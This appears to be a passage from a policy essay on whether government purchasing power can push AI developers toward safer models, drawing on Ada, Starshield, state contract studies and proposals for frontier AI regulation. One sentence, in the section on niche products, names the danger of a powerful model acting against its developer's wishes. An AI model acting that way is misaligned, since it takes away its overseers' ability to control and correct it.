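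Developers can still make separate versions for the government. In 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies that refuse less often when they handle classified material. It also loosened its contract terms for national security customers before the dispute over the remaining limits, as Bot Mutiny reported. SpaceX used its experience with the commercial Starlink satellite network to build Starshield, a dedicated government network, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). These examples suggest that M is often low enough for a supplier to meet a government's demands without changing its ordinary product, at least when the changes are limited to fine-tuning, filters or terms of use.

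The government also has powers that don't depend on how much it spends. It decides which models may run on classified networks and can restrict exports, as it did in June 2026. It also has information about weapons that developers cannot legally obtain on their own. In 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration helped Anthropic build a classifier that separates dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The agency's expertise, which Anthropic could not have bought elsewhere, reduced the cost of a safer design. The Defense Department had no comparable advantage over makers of programming languages.

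### The case for using contracts

Supporters of using government purchasing to make AI safer can point out that governments already buy AI and have to write contracts for it. Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari examined thousands of state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah for the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026). They found that 77 percent of the provisions were boilerplate. Only 5.3 percent dealt with transparency, 3 percent with cybersecurity and 2.4 percent with fairness and accountability. Kim and Kesari want standard clauses, stricter review of riskier systems and compulsory fact sheets from suppliers. They argue that states can do this without new AI laws, which are often hard to pass.

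Their figures are good evidence that agencies ask for less than they could, but weaker evidence on whether asking would change the product. In a separate collection of more than 600 state contracts, the median value was about $1 million, which is too little to make a large developer redesign a product. States can partly overcome this by buying together, with one state negotiating a contract that others adopt. In the model, a profit of 0.1 million from one state would not cover a development cost of 1 million, but 30 such states would be worth as much as the federal government in the example. Kim and Kesari warn that shared contracts can also tie many governments to the same bad terms for years.

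*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues that large buyers can steer the development of AI because suppliers want lucrative government contracts and will meet strict standards to get them. It compares this to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medical devices before they go on sale, which sets a minimum level of safety and comes with a duty to report later problems.

The parallel supports purchasing less well than it may seem to, because this review's power comes from controlling the whole market. A company that fails the review cannot legally sell the device to any American hospital, public or private, whereas an AI developer that fails a purchasing requirement can still sell to everyone else. The paper also accepts that buyers would first need widely agreed measures of AI safety and reliability.

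A better argument for purchasing is that it could help create those measures. An agency can pay for tests, try them on the models it buys and publish the methods that work. Private buyers could then use the same tests, and suppliers who did well would have a reason to advertise the results. This would reduce d, because customers who can recognize a safer product may be willing to pay for it. Ada's tools never attracted private customers in this way.

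### A small customer

Lipner concluded that the government was too small a market to change secure operating systems much, and Anthropic's figures suggest that this is even more true of AI. A developer that earns more than 99 percent of its revenue outside government will accept requirements that cost little, such as paperwork, incident reports and limits on the use of government data. GSA's AI clause consists largely of such terms. The developer has much less reason to accept a requirement that makes its main product slower or less capable.

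The government can have more influence than its share of developers' revenue suggests, as the reaction of Anthropic's private customers to the blacklist showed. Some safety measures are also cheap. If a filter would cost a developer 0.1 percent of its private profits, even a buyer with 1 percent of the market could make it worthwhile. The basic C2 security features reached private customers in much the same way. The government's small market share therefore limits how costly a requirement can be, but inexpensive requirements can still work.

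### A protected niche

The National Research Council wanted to keep Ada only for warfighting software. If the government took the same approach to AI, it would pay for specially reliable systems in a few areas, such as controlling weapons or managing power grids, and buy ordinary models for office work. This would avoid the problem of private customers, because the supplier would never have to change its main product. The government would only have to make G larger than F + M, by paying a premium if necessary.

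This is probably the easiest way for a government to get a safer system for its own use. Aircraft makers and railways already buy software on similar terms. But a niche product can fall behind. Ada's compilers often arrived late for new processors, and a specially tested AI model could be a generation old by the time it passed its tests. Officials would then be tempted to use the ordinary model.

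A niche product for the government also doesn't make the supplier's ordinary model safer. If the main danger is that criminals will misuse a public chatbot, or that a powerful model will act against its developer's wishes, a safer version inside the Pentagon does not reduce that danger. Developers might later use methods from the niche product more widely, as NVIDIA did when it adopted SPARK for its chips, but that took decades.

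### Rules for everyone

Others think safety duties should apply to developers regardless of who their customers are. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued that voluntary industry action would not be enough for the most capable models. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and powers to enforce compliance, possibly including licensing.

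In the model, a law of this kind means the supplier can no longer refuse without losing money. When d is 5 percent, giving everyone the safer design still leaves the supplier 3 million worse off, but leaving the market would cost it 100 million. A separate government version no longer helps, because private customers must get the safer design too. The law may also reduce d, because customers who would leave a cautious supplier for a bolder competitor have less reason to move if every competitor must take the same precautions. This fits Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's position.

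General rules may be harder for legislators to pass than contract terms, may not reach foreign developers, and affect everyone when they are wrong. The export restrictions of June 2026, for example, disrupted all of Anthropic's customers. A badly designed contract term does less damage, and an agency can drop it in the next contract.

A government might use contracts to try out a safety test before making it law. Agencies would need to record what the test cost suppliers, which failures it found and whether the models that passed caused fewer problems in use. The Defense Department lacked records of this kind for Ada.
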